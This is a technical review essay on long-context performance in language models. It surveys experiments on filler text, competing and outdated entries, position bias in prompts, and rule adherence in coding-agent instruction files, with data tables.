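In prompts of about 32,000 tokens, neutral numbers lowered the log-probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code by a median of only 0.004 nats. Competing statements lowered it by 4.76 nats, which made the right code more than a hundred times less likely. The model's accuracy stayed at 0.96 or above with neutral filler of any kind, but with competing statements it fell to 0.11–0.21 in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three of the other models did equally well with neutral filler, though Liu tested them with it only up to 4,000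 tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, whose accuracy slipped to 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

Almost all of the loss came from statements that gave the river another code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the average loss ranged across models from 0.02 to 0.34 nats when no statement contradicted the needed one, and from 1.38 to 3.24 nats when at least one did. Judging by the difference between these averages, contradictions account for 89% to 99% of the loss in the prompts that contained them. Statements about other nouns did hardly any harm. When Liu inserted up to five of them, their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss. By analogy, a note giving the version of the payroll service should barely interfere with a question about billing. Liu couldn't test this in longer prompts, because every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one real contradiction.

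These numbers overstate how badly the models read. Nothing in the prompt marks 4821 as the right code, so when another sentence gives the river a different one, the question has no single right answer and even a perfect reader could only guess. A reader that divided its confidence evenly among the needed sentence and k competing sentences would lose ln(k + 1) nats. The table compares that loss with the loss of Qwen2.5-1.5B in prompts of 2,048 tokens.

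| Rivals in the prompt | Measured loss (nats) | Loss from an even guess (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| 6 or more | 3.45 | 1.95 or more |

So about half of the measured loss was unavoidable. The rest may not reflect poor reading either, because an overconfident model loses more on this measure than one that hedges, even if both are right equally often. Accuracy was also roughly what guessing would produce. With at least one rival present, the five models scored between 0.25 and 0.52, while blind guessing would score 0.5 with one rival and 0.25 with three. These prompts are more like the choice between Ana and Ben in the billing example, which no model could settle, than the choice between versions 2.3 and 2.4, where the dates help.

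This weakness doesn't affect the finding that neutral filler does no harm, or the attention measurements. For each model, Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the needed sentence in the short prompt and recorded how much attention they gave it in every other prompt. The share fell from 0.51–0.77 in the short prompts to 0.17–0.31 in prompts with competing statements. Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%.

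That comparison somewhat favors attention over length, because the main analysis covered only 512 to 2,048 tokens and length can't explain much when it varies only fourfold. The gap remained between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens on the two models that Liu tested at those lengths, but that range is also fourfold. Liu also points out that the evidence is only predictive, because the experiment measured attention without changing it. Among prompts with no contradiction, where losses were small, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

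Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until the needed sentence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, and below that its losses rose steeply. An entry can apparently lose around half of the attention it gets in a short prompt before the answer suffers.

Liu also repeated the masking test. Masked filler lowered MMLU accuracy by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens on two models, much as Du and colleagues had found. But in the secret-code task, masked filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler left visible did not reduce it at all, so the damage must come from the masking itself. Liu attributes it to the long gaps that masking leaves in the position numbers, which do not occur in training.

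Blank spaces were also a poor substitute for ordinary text. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of white space. Both tests that Du and colleagues designed to remove distraction therefore used unusual input. Their results with ordinary essays don't have that problem. Liu didn't run a comparable reasoning test with more than 4,000 tokens of visible text.

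### Rivals that a careful reader could reject

Chroma, which makes retrieval software, tested 18 models on text containing sentences that resembled the answer but didn't fit the wording of the question. The question was about the best writing advice the user had received from a college classmate, and the correct answer was to write every week. Chroma wrote four competing sentences. One gave a college professor's advice, another the classmate's worst advice, and a third the advice of a high school classmate. The fourth gave what the user had once thought was the college classmate's best advice, "but not anymore", so it resembles an obsolete value. A careful reader of all five sentences can answer the question.

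One rival was enough to lower accuracy, and all four lowered it further. The harm grew as the prompt got longer. It also varied by rival, and in one set of tests one of the four did clearly more damage than the rest. Because the text made the right answer clear, these errors are better evidence of poor reading than the errors in the secret-code task. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi et al., 2023) had already shown that a single irrelevant sentence could disrupt a model's reasoning in a short prompt. Chroma found that models from the first half of 2025, including Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, still had this problem in long prompts.

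When they failed, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to reply that they could not find an answer, whereas the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

In another experiment, Chroma wrote eight versions of the needed sentence, some closer to the wording of the question than others. In short prompts, the better models found even the distant versions. As Chroma added unrelated text, accuracy fell faster for the distant versions than for the close ones. The attention formula predicts this pattern because a sentence that matches the question less well has a lower score, so its margin m over the filler is smaller and protects it less as N grows.

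Other results fit the formula less well. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the filler's sentences into random order than when it left the essays intact, although shuffling doesn't change the number of items or how closely each one resembles the question. Chroma had expected the opposite and offers no firm explanation.

The study also tested models on LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's past chats, which is closer to an assistant's daily work. One question asks how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Chroma ran 306 of these questions twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with the short version. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 replied to the gardening question that the chats contained no dates, though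 they did. This comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of competing entries, since the full history contained both. It does show how much an assistant could gain if its software picked out the right 300 tokens, but people prepared the short versions by hand, so it's far from certain that software could do the same.

### Eight near-identical requests

AI companies use a test called MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) to measure how well a model finds the right entry among competing ones. The model reads a long conversation in which a user makes nearly the same request several times. For example, the user might ask eight times for a poem about the same animal and get a different poem each time. The model then has to reproduce one of those poems, such as the third. Because all eight requests have the same words, the model can't find the right one by matching words and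 has to count them.

| Model | Score at 256,000 tokens | Score at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not given | 26.3% |

The Claude scores are for the eight-request version and come from longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model. R&D World took the Gemini score from the evaluation card that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. R&D World also warns that the test has changed and that Google moved to the harder eight-request version, so scores from different companies and dates are hard to compare.

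The two Claude models make a cleaner comparison because the number of requests to tell apart stayed at eight while the conversation grew fourfold. Their scores fell by 14 and 27 points. Length therefore did matter when there were competing requests, although the added conversation may have contained weaker competing entries of its own. The difference between the models was larger than either drop. Opus 4.7, released in April 2026 as the successor to Opus 4.6, scored 33 points lower at the same length. allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* notes that it was better at software engineering, vision and following instructions. A newer model can be worse at telling similar entries apart even if it is better at most things, so a team that upgrades its assistant should test this separately.

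These scores come from models that are now several releases old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, lists only ProgramBench under long context. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and the MRCR scores of its older models are a poor guide to how Fable 5.2 handles competing entries.

### Why the findings on length differ

Much of the disagreement between Liu and Du and colleagues comes from the tasks they chose. In Liu's task the model copies a number, which it can do once the needed sentence gets enough attention, and more attention doesn't help. Du and colleagues asked for arithmetic, code and exam answers, which take several steps, and a mistake at any step spoils the result. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning. The Shakespeare experiments provide the test that both papers lack, using ordinary visible text, no competing entries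 and fairly large recent models. Scores on olympiad problems fell by between 2.5 and 10 points, a real loss but much smaller than the large drops that white space and masking caused in some of the small models.

The wording of Liu's question also made extra length look less harmful than it usually is. The prompt ended with "The secret code of the river is", which exactly matched the needed sentence up to the code itself, so that sentence stood out from the random numbers about as much as any sentence could. Real users seldom repeat the wording of an entry. Someone who asks "who do I call if payments break tonight?" needs the entry "On call: Ana", which shares only one word with the question. Chroma's results for questions worded differently from the needed text suggest that a few hundred unrelated entries would do more harm in a case like this.

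Extra length and a rival entry can together cause a failure that neither would cause alone. In the attention formula, 250 fillers that each score 5 below the needed entry leave it with a share of 0.37, just above the point at which Qwen2.5-1.5B began to fail. A single rival scoring 0.5 below the needed entry leaves it with 0.62, well above that point. With both the fillers and the rival, the share falls to 0.30, below the point of failure. That would explain why Chroma's rivals did more damage in longer prompts, even though filler reduces the attention on the rival and the needed entry in equal proportion. The threshold comes from one small model and the scores are made up, so these numbers are only an illustration.

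For a simple lookup, such as which version is in production, the evidence favours looking for competing entries before cutting harmless ones like the calendar. Liu draws the same conclusion and recommends resolving conflicting statements before they reach the model. On a hard problem that needs only a few of the entries, however, even harmless text can make the model check its work less, so it is worth copying the relevant facts into a fresh prompt, as Du and colleagues did, provided that the model can reliably find them.

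## Where an entry sits in the prompt

Once software has chosen its entries, it has to put them in order. In the billing example, it could place E4, the correct status report, first, last or between two calendar items without changing its wording. A position effect is a change in accuracy caused only by moving an entry. If the effect is large, a true and useful entry in a bad position may help no more than a missing one, and reordering would be an easy fix. Experiments in 2023 found large effects in some models. Most tests of newer and larger models find small effects or none, though differences between the tests make them hard to compare.

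### Twenty passages and one answer

Most of the concern about position goes back to *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Liu, Lin and colleagues. (The secret-code experiment is separate work by a single author named Liu.) The team gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a set of short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage in each set contained the answer. The others were the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. The team then moved the answer passage up and down the list and kept everything else the same. Twenty passages came to about 3,000 tokens.

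| Model | No passages | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower when the answer was in the tenth passage than when it was given no passages. The same model scored 88.3% when given only the passage with the answer. With 30 passages, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a larger context window scored lower than it did with no passages at five of the seven answer positions tested.

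Only GPT-3.5-Turbo showed a net harm, however, and only its results form a steep version of the U-shaped curve the paper is known for. The other three models stayed at least 7 points above their baselines wherever the answer was placed. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than 5 points across positions, while LongChat-13B did best with the answer at the start and recovered little when it was at the end.

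Liu and colleagues tested two other explanations for the U-shaped curve. The passages without the answer normally appeared in descending order of relevance, so a model might have learned to favor passages near the top. Shuffling them and telling the model that the order was random changed the scores slightly, but the curve stayed U-shaped. Replacing them with random Wikipedia passages raised every model's accuracy but did not remove the U-shape, so competition between similar passages was not the whole cause.

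In a simpler task, the prompt listed up to 300 pairs of random identifiers, about 16,000 tokens, and asked for the partner of one identifier. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect. The larger-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped to 45.6% when the pair was in the worst position, but it scored 100% when the question appeared both before and after the list. These models process text from left to right, so a question that appears only at the end can't affect how they process the pairs before it. On the Wikipedia task, repeating the question helped slightly when the answer passage came first and hurt slightly elsewhere.

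### Why early tokens gain influence

The left-to-right rule, called causal masking, lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. This gives early tokens an advantage that grows with the number of layers, because each layer rebuilds every token's internal state from the states in the layer below. For example, a prompt might have three tokens, with each layer giving equal weight to a token and those before it. After one layer, the third token's state is one third of each token. In the next layer it averages three states: one that is all token 1, one that is half token 1 and half token 2, and its own even mix. Token 1 now makes up 11/18 of the result (61%), token 2 makes up 5/18 (28%) and token 3 makes up 2/18 (11%).

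*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) showed that masking favours earlier positions in this way as networks get deeper, and that the usual methods of encoding the distance between tokens offset it only partly. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the exact curve for an untrained network. Random weights give no token a systematically higher score than another, so plain averaging is a good description of what such a network does. For a long prompt, the influence of a token on the final state is

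ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

Here x is the token's position as a fraction of the prompt, from just above 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and H is the number of layers. The average of ρ over the whole prompt is 1. With one layer, ρ is 1 everywhere, so position makes no difference. With H = 3, ρ is (ln 1/x)²/2. A token 1% of the way in then has an influence of about 10.6 (ln 100 = 4.61), compared with 0.24 for a token halfway through (ln 2 = 0.69). The first tenth of the prompt accounts for about 60% of all influence and the second half for about 3%.

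On this formula alone, the end of the prompt would be the worst place of all. Residual connections restore it. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of each token's state passes through unmixed. If each layer takes a share α from the average and keeps 1 − α of the token's own state, the influence becomes

ρ(x) = (1−α)^H δ(1−x) + Σ C(H,r) (1−α)^(H−r) α^r (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r−1)!

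where the sum runs from r = 1 to H. The symbol δ puts the whole of the first term on the last token: it is the part of that token's state that skipped the averaging in every layer. In the sum, r counts the layers where averaging did take place, and C(H,r) is the number of ways to choose them. With H = 3 and α = ½, the last token keeps an eighth of all influence for itself. The rest of the curve falls from 3.4 at x = 0.01 to 0.66 at the halfway point and 0.38 just before the end.

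So this curve is lowest right before the last token, rather than in the middle. In a real prompt, the last token usually belongs to the question or to the formatting after it, so the extra term doesn't directly help the last entry. In a trained model, the advantage covers more than the last token. Chowdhury measured Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers, and found high influence over roughly the last 10–15% of the prompt.

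The same measurements confirmed the theory for random weights, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the predicted and measured orderings of positions. Training raised the ratio of influence between the most and least influential positions from about 100 to about 1,000. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) models trained networks in a similar way. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its predictions came much closer to measured influence than those of two simpler methods.

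Influence in these papers means how much the model's state shifts when one token changes slightly. Chowdhury states that this does not measure retrieval accuracy, and the exact formula covers only untrained networks. In a trained model, a token with little influence on average can matter a great deal when it contains the answer. The theory explains why a model starts out at a disadvantage in the middle of the prompt, but a developer can't use it to predict how many questions the model will get wrong when the answer is there.

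### How training data could reward both ends

Training might also teach a model to favour the start and end of a prompt. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), whose paper is also called *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models trained to recall the whole list in any order tended to start from the beginning, while training to recall only the last one to seven items improved recall near the end. When the researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 on both tasks together, recall was U-shaped. A newer design, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, recalled nearly everything and showed the U-shape only in which item it recalled first.

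Ordinary text plausibly makes both demands, since the next word often depends on the last sentence and sometimes on something much earlier. But only the preference for the end follows directly from the training task. When the task is to recall a whole list, every item matters equally, so the preference for the start needs a further cause. Salvatore and colleagues found evidence that this cause is causal masking. T5, whose encoder reads the list in both directions, was about equally likely to begin its recall at any point on the list. When the researchers disrupted the attention heads that focus heavily on the first few tokens, the preference for the start disappeared and whole-list recall got worse, but recall of the last few items was unaffected.

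Results on real questions agree with this. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Flan-UL2, another model with a two-way encoder, varied in accuracy by only 1.9 points across positions when the prompt was no longer than the texts it had trained on. On longer prompts, it too did worse when the relevant text was in the middle.

More training can at least partly overcome the architecture's handicap. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked the open model Hunyuan-A13B as it trained further on long texts. At first, in prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model gave the right answer a much lower probability when the needed text lay 30–80% of the way in than when it lay nearer either end. That gap narrowed substantially as training went on.

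### Tests of newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Wikipedia experiment in October with models up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. It again used 20 documents and five positions, with 500 questions in each of four languages. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions, with extended reasoning turned off.

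| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

For GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, the same calculation gives 22 points. A gap of 2 or 3 points is 10 to 15 questions out of 500, and chance alone would produce a positive gap because the measure subtracts the score at the worst position from the score at the best. The effect probably persists, though, because most of the models still did somewhat better with the document at the beginning or end than in the middle. Even the smallest model's gap in English was under 7 points, which shows that a thousandfold difference in influence, like the one in Qwen2-0.5B, is a poor predictor of how many answers will be wrong.

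Position mattered even less when models reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with and without this kind of thinking, and describe thinking models as nearly immune to position. They also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. Without it, the model had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of these cases, and had not cited the most relevant document in another 28%. Much of the gain therefore came from handling competing documents better, which helps wherever the needed document is in the prompt. Thinking also costs more and takes longer.

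Order still affects newer models in some tasks. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2's score varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese depending on which letter marked the correct option, even with a prompt to think step by step.

In *General Decision Models*, another paper from October 2026, Duan, Lin and colleagues did find lower accuracy in the middle. They compared Jev, a commercial model that selects from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. Each test question depended on one sentence hidden in 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three models were least accurate when that sentence lay near the middle, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4%. This evidence is less controlled than the Wikipedia experiment. Duan and colleagues sorted existing test questions into five groups by the position of the supporting sentence, rather than moving the same sentence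 through the same text, so the groups may differ in other ways.

Chroma, by contrast, tested its needed sentences at 11 positions and eight prompt lengths. It found no notable variation in accuracy by position, though it limited that conclusion to finding one sentence in a long text. Position did matter in another task in the same report, where models had to copy a long run of one repeated word containing a single odd word, such as "apples" among thousands of "apple". They put the odd word in the right place most often when it came early, especially in long runs. To place it correctly, a model had to find the word and also keep track of how many words it had already written.

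### Rules in an instruction file

An instruction file differs from a document that answers a question because the model has to keep applying the file's rules as it works. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether a rule's position in the file matters. The rule told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". McMillan put it at five positions in a 250-line CLAUDE.md and ran 50 coding sessions for each position, using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

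| Line of the rule | Functions that followed it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67.7% |
| 63 | 63.2% |
| 128 | 64.0% |
| 187 | 64.0% |
| 250 | 61.8% |

Without the file, Sonnet 4.6 wrote the comment in none of 524 functions, so the rule clearly worked. But the differences between positions could easily be due to chance, and there was no sign of a U-shape. If position had any effect, it was a slight advantage for the top line. The study could have missed an effect smaller than about 6 points. Comparisons of the middle and bottom lines in files of 100 and 500 lines showed no sign that position mattered more in longer files.

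These results concern a rule's position within the file, not within the prompt. The whole file loads near the start of a session, so moving a rule from line 2 to line 250 shifts it only slightly compared with the length of the code, tool results and messages that come after it.

The strongest pattern McMillan found does involve that later text. With each additional function the agent wrote in a session, the odds that it followed the rule fell by 5.6% on average. The decline was much steeper in one of the five tasks, building an analytics page, while another, adding a login system, showed no steady decline. The growing distance from the rule could be a cause, but so could the growing length of the session or the kind of code agents tend to write later. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test. Compliance also varied far more by task, from 45.1%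 to 84.4%, than by the rule's line number.

### What could explain the disagreement

Model size may explain some of the improvement, since the gaps in the retest shrink from Qwen3-1.7B upwards, but it can't explain all of it. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that the smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, did best with information at the end of the prompt, and that the U-shape appeared only at 13 and 70 billion. Qwen3-32B is less than half the size of the largest Llama-2, yet its English scores varied by just 2.8 points in 2026. Better training on long texts probably explains much of the improvement, as the Hunyuan experiment suggests.

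Li and colleagues also used different surrounding documents, drawn at random from the same set of questions and answers, so most were closer to filler than to rivals. For their long-prompt test *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) chose rivals by search because they considered random passages less realistic and too easy. The easier documents may have hidden some of the position effect in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. They are unlikely to account for the whole drop from 22 points to 2, because in 2023 the U-shape remained when random passages replaced the rivals.

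Prompt length could matter too, though studies disagree about how. *Counting-Stars* (2024) could not strongly confirm the dip in its long prompts and suggested that it occurs only for certain tasks, lengths or models. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, proposed that the dip depends on how much of the context window the prompt fills. In six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the dip was strongest when the prompt filled no more than half of the window. In fuller prompts, the advantage of the start faded while the advantage of the end held steady, so accuracy improved as the needed text moved closer to the end.

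That rule fits many of the conflicting results, but not the original experiment. Twenty passages filled about 72% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's window and only 18% of its larger-window version's, yet the two models' scores were within 0.3 points of each other at every position, and both were highest when the answer came first. The rule also doesn't explain Chroma's result, because Chroma tested prompts of many lengths, up to each model's limit.

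Veseli and colleagues have stronger evidence on why position affects reasoning. They gave models facts such as "Julie is younger than Julian" and "Samantha is younger than Julie", then asked for either a stated fact or a conclusion from both, such as whether Samantha is younger than Julian. When they counted only cases where the model had found the stated fact, the effect of position on the conclusions largely disappeared. So a middle position mostly makes text harder to find. If the sentence in Chroma's test was easy to find anywhere, that would explain why a middle position did no visible harm there. It also makes sense that thinking helps, because a model that writes out its reasoning can search the prompt again before it answers.

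No single study here tests a leading 2026 model by moving the same entry around among similar, competing entries in a prompt of 100,000 tokens or more. That case would arise in an assistant with years of notes and calendars, and neither the 2-point gap nor Chroma's null result is enough to establish whether position matters there.

### Ordering entries now

For a large model answering in English from a few thousand tokens, the order of unrelated entries changes the score by perhaps 2 points, and by less if the model reasons before answering. Keeping an important entry out of the middle is still worthwhile with small models, and probably with fast models that answer in a single step. Which end is better depends on the model. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LongChat-13B did best with the answer at the start, MPT-30B-Instruct did best with it at the end, and the six open models did better with it at the end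 when their windows were nearly full. A team can test this by running a few hundred of its own questions with the same entry in three places.

Repeating the question before and after the entries adds only a few tokens. It can greatly improve exact lookups in a long list, at least in older models, but it made little difference on questions about documents. Moving rules within an instruction file has no demonstrated benefit.

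Ordering also requires the software to identify which entry matters. If it can rank that entry first, it can usually leave out the lowest-ranked ones too. Liu and colleagues found that increasing the number of retrieved passages from 20 to 50 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3. A shorter list would have lost little accuracy and left fewer passages in the middle, where the model can miss the answer.

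The billing prompt has only seven short entries, so it has almost no middle. The order of E1 and E4 could still affect the answer, because a model may treat whichever version number comes later in the prompt as the newer one.

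## Outdated entries

How much damage a stale entry does depends on what else is in the prompt. Suppose E1, Monday's report that production runs version 2.3, is the only billing entry the software loads. The model has no sign that anything has changed. If the prompt also contains E4, which gives version 2.4, the model has to work out which entry is newer. In a harder case, no entry states the new version number, but one mentions that customers like the new invoice layout, which only version 2.4 can produce. The model has to infer from this that E1 is out of date.

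### Only the obsolete value

When the obsolete value is the only one available, models nearly always use it. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3 on requests such as "book my usual airline", with three options each. They measured reliance, the share of cases in which the model acts on the obsolete value, separately from net harm. Net harm can still be small when a model always relies on the obsolete value, if the model would have been wrong without it.

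In the 150 scenarios of the paper's Benefit suite, a model needed the stored fact to answer. Without it, all four models were right 35–37% of the time, about as often as guessing. When the stored fact was out of date, reliance on it was 0.92 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.99 to 1.00 for those with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, and accuracy fell 33 to 37 points below that baseline. These figures are weak evidence of how well the models read, because nothing in the prompt gave the current value and the models had to pick one of the options. Accuracy fell because the models no longer made lucky guesses.

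An assistant with tools can look the value up again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do so when they should in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. They wrote 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user then asked a question that depended on the result. Each conversation had three versions that differed only in how much time passed before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should look again or answer directly, and the researchers kept only the 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly agreed. They scored each model by averaging its success rates on cases that called for another lookup and cases that didn't, so guessing would earn 50%.

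Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. That was to be expected, because the three versions of a conversation then read the same. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. With timestamps, most models looked things up more often, including when people thought it unnecessary. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces contained a timestamp.

A general reminder about elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most of the other models. Training small open models on such decisions produced large gains. All these models are more than a year old, but a team using a newer one should still test whether a date alone prompts a fresh lookup before relying on it.

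### The current value beside the obsolete one

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured the harm from a single obsolete statement while keeping the prompt the same size. They used a benchmark task made of numbered statements, in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. For each of 74 questions, they compared two sets of four statements. One set contained the current statement and three unrelated ones, and the other had the obsolete statement in place of one of the unrelated ones.

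| Model | With three unrelated statements | With one swapped for the obsolete statement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

The swap turned 50 correct answers into wrong ones across the two models, and in all 50 the model gave the obsolete value. The prompt had included the rule that higher numbers were newer. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026), a study of the same benchmark, describes the task as "explicit last-write state tracking", which ordinary code can do.

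The test favored the obsolete values, however, because the benchmark's updates are invented and often contradict what models learned in training. One question is who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The earlier statement gives the correct answer, Pierre Beaumarchais, and the later one gives Thomas Kyd. Both models answered "Thomas Kyd" when the earlier statement was absent, so training alone did not make them ignore the update. But the earlier statement and the training may have reinforced each other, and the experiment can't show how much harm an obsolete value does when training doesn't support it. The researchers had also used the same 74 questions to develop their prompt.

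In a second experiment, a search program picked statements from a history of 455 and added them to the prompt, up to a set limit. When the limit rose from 64 tokens (about 4 statements) to 512 (about 34), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%. The prompt always included the current statement and any obsolete version of it, so the decline came from the other statements.

Obsolete statements explain the low scores in this test better than they explain the decline. With the 64-token limit, the model correctly answered all 26 questions without an obsolete version but only 25.7% of the 74 with one. From there, accuracy fell by similar amounts in the two groups, 11.5 and 13.5 points respectively. With a longer history of 2,310 statements, however, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%, and the whole loss came from questions with an obsolete version, where it fell from 55.6% to 34.9%.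 That fits the earlier calculation, in which filler and a rival together cause a failure that neither would cause alone.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used real changes, such as a cyclist moving to another team, instead of invented ones. It compared two ways of filling a prompt with up to five statements for each of 468 questions. Both methods put the same statement first, and it was current in about 99% of cases. One method nearly always included older versions of the same fact further down, and the other never did.

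| Model | Dates shown | Without older versions | With older versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 98.3% | 32.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | No | 97.9% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | Yes | 97.2% | 95.7% |

Without dates, nothing in the text showed which version was current, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. Each fact had about two values on average, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Qwen2.5-14B did worse than that, probably because it tended to use whichever statement came last. In a related test, the software moved the newer of the two best matches to the front, and accuracy was 22.9 points lower than with unsorted results. When Murshed reversed the order, accuracy was 13.9 points higher than with unsorted results.

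Even the undated mixtures did no net harm on average. With no statements, Qwen2.5-14B answered 8.8% of the questions and GLM-4.6 answered 24.4%. Including the year in each statement removed nearly all of the remaining damage and added only a few tokens. However, the years in this test were always correct.

Years worked very well for Murshed, but Qwen2.5-7B scored only 44.6% with numbered statements and an explicit rule. The reason for the difference is unclear. Qwen2.5-7B was half the size of Murshed's model, a year may be a more familiar cue than a serial number, and the training data favoured many of the obsolete values. No experiment varied these factors separately.

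How much a whole system loses also depends on how often stale entries get into the prompt. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) expresses this as

P(pass) = (1 − π) p₀ + π p₁

where π is the share of prompts that contain harmful stale entries, p₀ is the pass rate without them and p₁ is the pass rate with them. The paper reports p₀ = 0.758 and p₁ = 0.060. A system that lets such entries into 8% of its prompts should therefore beat one that lets them into 27% by 0.19 × 0.698, or about 13 points. The observed gap was 12. The drop from 0.758 to 0.060 overstates what an average stale entry does, since π counts only entries already judged harmful, and prompts that attract them may also contain harder questions.

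### Long chains of updates

A store that never deletes old values may hold dozens of them for one fact. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each category received between 3 and 400 values, mixed in with updates to the others, and the model then had to give the last value for every category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 to 20 updates lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. By 400 updates, accuracy had fallen to zero for almost all the medium-sized models, while the largest still did fairly well.

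With few updates, a wrong answer was usually one of the values just before the last. With more updates, wrong answers came from further back in the stream. With the most updates, models increasingly gave either the earliest values or values that had never appeared.

More updates also mean a longer prompt, so Wang and Sun ran a test with the text length fixed. They gave all 46 categories either 125 or 350 updates but varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when it had to report two and scored under 5% when it had to report all 46. Neither length nor the number of old values per category can explain that drop, since both stayed the same. Much of the difficulty seems to have come from reporting dozens of values at once. An assistant that has to give only the billing version faces a much easier task.

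In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) better separated the effect of outdated values from that of prompt length. They asked models for the current value of one variable and added unrelated lines to keep the prompts equally long. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable had never changed, but got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of that variable. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters tolerated more changes but still made errors with 64 old values in the prompt.

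When the model answered with an old value, the current one could usually still be recovered from its internal state. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's internal state at the moment it answered. On prompts where the model gave an old value, the classifier assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%, compared with a few per cent when trained on shuffled labels. The model's attention had shifted towards the old values.

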